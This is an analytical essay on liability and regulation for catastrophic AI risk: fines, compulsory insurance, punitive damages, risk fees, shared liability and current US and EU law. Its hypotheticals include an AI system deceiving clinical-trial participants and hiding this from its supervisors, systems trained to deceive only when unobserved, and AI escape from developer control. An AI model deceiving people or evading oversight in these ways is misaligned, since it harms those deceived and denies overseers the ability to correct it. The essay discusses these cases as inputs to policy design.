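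A fine for skipping a precaution can work despite the ceiling at V, because it only has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping. In the worked example, a $2 trillion developer spends $7.8 billion on care when $12.4 billion would be efficient. Spending the efficient amount would leave it about $2.8 billion worse off, after allowing for the smaller chance of losing the company. A fine slightly larger than that, if it were certain to be imposed, would change the developer's decision, even though the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of harm. If regulators might not notice the shortfall, the fine has to be larger.

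| Chance that regulators notice | Fine needed | Share of the developer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.8 billion | 0.14% |
| 50% | $5.6 billion | 0.28% |
| 10% | $28 billion | 1.4% |
| 1% | $280 billion | 14% |
| 0.1% | $2.8 trillion | 140% |

When developers are fined for risk before any harm occurs, the limit on how much they can be penalized becomes a problem again only if inspectors almost never notice the risk. A fine can also come within months, and it protects third parties as well as customers.

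But regulators have to know how much care to require. If they required only $5 billion of care, the rule would change nothing, because the developer already spends more. If they required $30 billion, the developer would either spend an extra $17.6 billion to prevent less than $2 billion of expected harm or give up on the model. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no regulator can write rules that would ensure their safety. Weil argues that rules are good for spreading established practices, but that a developer that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for new ones.

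Shavell's companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed that combining regulation with liability can work better than using either alone. The rule can then be less strict than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes firms with a lot to lose to take more care than the rule requires.

### Compulsory assets and insurance

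A government that can't judge how careful a firm is can still decide who may take part in a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies two ways of doing this. One is to admit only people or firms with enough assets. That keeps out those who would take the least care, but also some whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. For a $20 trillion catastrophe, a requirement equal to the full harm would exclude every company in the world. In this model, the requirement also doesn't make those who already meet it more careful.

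Another way is compulsory insurance. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay only $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. A law requiring $500,000 of cover would raise the cost to $5,000, the fair premium, so they would be less likely to go ahead with something that isn't worth the risk.

As with voluntary insurance, the effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the insured person is. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $500 in premiums, whereas it would save an uninsured person only $100. If it can't, insurance makes people less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. Shavell concludes that requiring a minimum level of assets may then be better.

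For AI, Trout recommends a law requiring only the few leading developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more. Policies couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or help with weapons of mass destruction, and developers couldn't insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout thinks a law requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm would do much less, because insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude the catastrophes.

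Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and Trout expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a *mutual*, an insurer they own together. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to create a joint pool.

Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. The industry's liability insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout also cites studies of pollution insurance. In those studies, insuring firms against frequent small spills sometimes made them less careful, while insuring them against rare large ones, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful.

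The premium would give a very large developer almost no reason to change. Suppose the $2 trillion developer spent the extra $4.6 billion on care and cut its risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%. The fair premium on a $2 billion policy would fall by only $1.8 million. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover until the developer took the precautions it wanted. The insurer would then be acting as a kind of regulator, but its own losses would be limited to $2 billion.

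Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would be good regulators. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they say the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers would find it very hard to compare how risky different AI companies are. Trout agrees that this is a serious problem but points out that a government agency would face it too. Insurers can also require particular safeguards without pricing them precisely, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use a second login step.

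Trout's case studies give some support to both sides. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but they did not foresee the September 11 attacks or the long COVID-19 lockdowns. They could easily fail to foresee an AI catastrophe too. A law that made one insurer spend its time imagining such events might still help, since insurers priced terrorism better once they were aware of the risk.

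### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer can't pay for a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes making it pay more for near misses. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse, courts would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victims' own losses.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures some into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

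Some small failures are more closely connected to catastrophes than others. Weil allows for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where the punitive award for one victim is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from harms the developer can pay for. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if doing so cuts the risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the harms the developer can pay for.

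Suppose N is $2 billion and the system did $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million by miscalculating doses. If E is 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculated doses, the average is 0.6. The deceived victims would share about $1.67 billion, and the victims of miscalculated doses would share about $330 million. Most of what the developer pays would be for deception, the failure more likely to share a cause with a catastrophe.

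Charging developers for risk before any harm occurs could cover even the risk of extinction, after which nobody could sue. At the official US value of a life, the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be about $112 billion, which a developer worth $2 trillion could pay.

But the proposal works fully only if near misses are common enough. With a 0.1% chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe, N is $20 billion. If a near miss is certain to come first, an award of $20 billion makes the developer bear the whole risk. If the chance of a near miss is only 10%, the award has to be $200 billion. If it is below 1%, the award would have to exceed the developer's $2 trillion value, which is the most it can lose. There must therefore be at least ten near misses for every catastrophe, and ten is again the ratio of h to V. Weil accepts that developers would still take too much risk if they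 expected few near misses.

Developers might also suppress the warning signs without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula divides N among the victims, so if a developer prevented half of the 100 injuries, the other 50 victims would receive $40 million each and the developer would save very little. It would save the $2 billion only by preventing all 100. A developer might end up training a system that deceives people only when nobody is likely to find out.

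Weil concedes this danger and wants courts to weight EP heavily because of it, but courts can do so only in cases that reach them. A developer could offer each participant in the drug trial $1 million to settle quietly. Each participant would receive ten times their loss, and the developer would pay only a twentieth of the punitive bill.

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also argues that juries' estimates would vary widely and that developers might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Such awards might also violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in the drug trial would be 200 times the compensation.

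Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the same risk, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. That seems right, but the jury would still have to choose between estimates of, say, 0.02% and 2%, which would make the bill $200 million or $20 billion.

### A fee for the risk itself

Trout's alternative would charge developers before any near miss. They would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. If the fee equalled the expected harm, p(x)h, the developer would minimise x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise. Spending another $4.6 billion on care would cut the $2 trillion developer's fee from $20 billion to $2 billion, so it would spend the money.

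In principle, this fee fixes all four weaknesses. It works like a pollution tax and is based on the harm to everyone, including harm larger than V. The developer pays it before any harm occurs, so collecting it doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue.

The government would still have to estimate p(x). Trout suggests a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert answers a question about risk and predicts what the others will answer. The government then pays more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as enough others do too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

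Even honest experts can misjudge the risk. If half of them put the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe at 0.01% and the other half at 1%, the fee should be $2 billion or $200 billion, depending on who is right.

Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the fee also reflected each developer's precautions, it would reward developers for training smaller models but not for taking more care. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover. The government based those fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

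The fees would help pay for safety research that benefits the whole industry. Under Trout's scheme, the government would add money to projects that several developers support. If four developers gave $1 million each to a project, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

### Making rivals or shareholders pay the rest

Other proposals still impose the penalty after the harm but spread it over more companies. Under Friedman's plan, if one AI company couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the others would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, according to a formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

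If the others paid only after the responsible company had run out of money, that company would still lose only V. Its own incentive would not change, but its rivals would have a strong reason to watch it. If the $2 trillion developer's rivals were worth $8 trillion together, raising the developer's care to the efficient level would save them $7.2 billion in expected payments and leave the developer only $2.8 billion worse off. Both sides would therefore gain if the rivals paid the developer $3 billion to be more careful.

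Friedman expects rivals to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. Rivals understand the technology better than regulators, so they may notice problems sooner. But each would prefer the others to pay for the monitoring, and a company may not want a competitor examining its unreleased models. An AI catastrophe could also wreck the industry's value, so the $8 trillion might not be available to compensate victims.

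The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond the combined total of roughly $15 billion, and Congress decides whether to help any remaining victims.

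At first the government provided $500 million of cover above the private insurance, but from the 1970s the operators' contributions replaced the government's cover. The operators have never had to make those contributions. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private cover.

The Fukushima disaster cost more than ten times what the American nuclear fund under the Price-Anderson Act could pay. Weil thinks the act makes sense as a way to compensate victims but is a poor model for AI because it limits what companies owe. Weil argues that AI developers should bear the risk of the largest disasters so that they have a reason to prevent them. Trout is less worried about a limit if it is high enough, because most precautions against a very large disaster would be the same for a somewhat smaller one.

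The act also shows that an industry can agree to pay for its members' accidents. But the government strictly inspected nuclear operators too, so the act's record is weak evidence of how safe they would have been under shared liability alone.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for harms such as accidents and pollution. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their stake in the company. If a developer worth $2 trillion did $20 trillion of harm, someone with $10,000 of its shares would lose the $10,000 and owe another $90,000.

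Investors would then have a reason to find out how much harm a company could do before buying its shares. A careless developer's share price would fall before any accident, making it more expensive to raise money. California had a rule of this kind until 1931. Hansmann and Kraakman would generally place the liability on whoever owned the shares when managers first realised that large claims were likely, so that shareholders couldn't escape it by selling when trouble appeared.

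Collecting the money would be hard. Many shareholders couldn't pay nine times what they had invested, and a catastrophe would reduce their other savings too. The legal scholar Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that risky companies' shares would end up with investors whom American courts couldn't reach. The proposal would probably raise the ceiling a good deal, but not to $20 trillion.

### What lawsuits reveal and discourage

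Lawsuits can also strengthen reputational penalties by showing customers company conduct they couldn't have seen, as Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022). Under strict liability, a court may need to know only that a product caused the harm. Under negligence, lawyers have to show what the company knew and did, so they obtain internal documents and question staff under oath. Customers and reporters can then use this evidence to judge the company.

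After Brooke Melton died in a crash in a General Motors car, her parents sued the company, and an engineer working for them found that it had redesigned a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number. General Motors later recalled 2.6 million cars because of the fault, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. California's case against OpenAI could reveal just as much about how the company tests its agents, although a settlement might keep some of that information private.

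But anything a developer learns about the dangers of its models can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing what they find. This is true of most industries, but it matters more for AI because so much of the expertise is inside a few companies. Nobody yet understands the risk of losing control of AI systems well, and learning more about such risks may be the most urgent task.

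Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent AI testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence. Victims would then have less need for inside expertise.

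Liability can make a developer in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose the $2 trillion developer has already caused an accident and expects to pay $1.9 trillion when the case ends, perhaps years later. Its owners have only $100 billion left to lose. In the worked example, they would cut spending on care for the next model from $7.8 billion to $1.8 billion, raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 2%. They might also rush out a risky model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would reduce this danger somewhat, because a jury might hold the later recklessness against the company.

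Legislators could change some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that harms someone should pay extra damages if it failed to disclose the incident or hadn't hired independent investigators to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors could have to pay with their own money if they hadn't hired outside evaluators, or if their company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

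Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking their work. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged. Ramakrishnan now thinks they are emerging.

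The argument is persuasive about deliberate ignorance, because a developer that has to test for a danger can't protect itself by not looking. It could still run weak tests, so the case for having outsiders check the tests is at least as strong as the case for requiring them.

### What heavier liability could cost

Making developers pay for all the harm they risk could keep some useful models from being released. At the efficient level of care, the model in the worked example costs $12.4 billion in care and $2 billion in remaining expected harm, or $14.4 billion in total. Suppose it would earn the developer $11 billion and bring users another $20 billion of benefit that they don't pay for. The model is worth releasing, but a developer that had to bear the full cost would not release it.

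Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a court deciding what counts as reasonable care can consider benefits to other people. Weil would keep strict liability and reward those benefits with grants, prizes or tax credits. Weil's approach is tidier in theory, but someone would have to work out which benefits deserve a subsidy, which may be as hard as estimating the risk.

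High premiums would burden small companies most. If the annual premium is 10% of the policy limit, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. That is trivial for Anthropic, but it is more than 3% of the value of a developer worth $6 billion. Trout would avoid this by applying the requirement only to the leading developers, or by setting lower limits for smaller ones. But a small developer with little to lose may be the kind that most needs watching.

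Rules can be too strict as well. Weil says that American safety regulation has almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, although nuclear plants have proved much safer than those burning coal or gas. If the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal plants, rules meant to prevent accidents may have caused deaths from air pollution. A rule that delayed a medical AI model by a year could do similar harm, and nobody would be able to identify the patients affected.

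### What the law requires now

Current laws mostly try to make risk visible. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Enforceable from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
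|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as passed | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans and to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also bars them from punishing staff who report serious dangers. The EU goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it, which could cost the developer far more than a fine.

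The American fines are tiny compared with the incentives they would need to change. The $2 trillion developer gains $2.8 billion by taking too little care, so it would need to expect about 2,800 of California's maximum fines to offset that gain. The European fine of 3% of annual revenue comes closer, at about $1.4 billion for a company with $46 billion in revenue. Developers may still obey the American laws, because getting caught would embarrass them and the duties cost little to meet. But a company that writes its own safety plan can avoid breaking it by promising very little.

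California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, considers the veto a mistake. SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

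EU member states also have until December 9, 2026 to write into national law a directive that makes companies strictly liable for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, including AI. This will help customers and bystanders who can show that a defect harmed them, but it does nothing about harm larger than the company can pay for.

### Proposals before Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed recent proposal from inside the industry comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development but calls for legislation based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

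- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
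- A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a model is the strongest of these, because it takes effect before the harm and doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay. It would also cover internal models like those behind the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators could see precautions that customers can't. None of the five principles would make developers pay more for the harm they do, so a developer that passed every test would have the same financial incentives as before.

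A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October was narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a release only if the model could cause roughly the level of harm that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to convince a federal judge in Washington. Evaluators would register with the department and report such dangers within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but the developer could pay the evaluators.

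Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refuses to cooperate can put the public at risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic has on its own begun waiting 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on improving future models. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays put Anthropic at a real but small disadvantage in a race, and it can stop imposing them on itself whenever it likes.

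*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, said that some Republicans may be willing to work with them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any such law and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override the veto.
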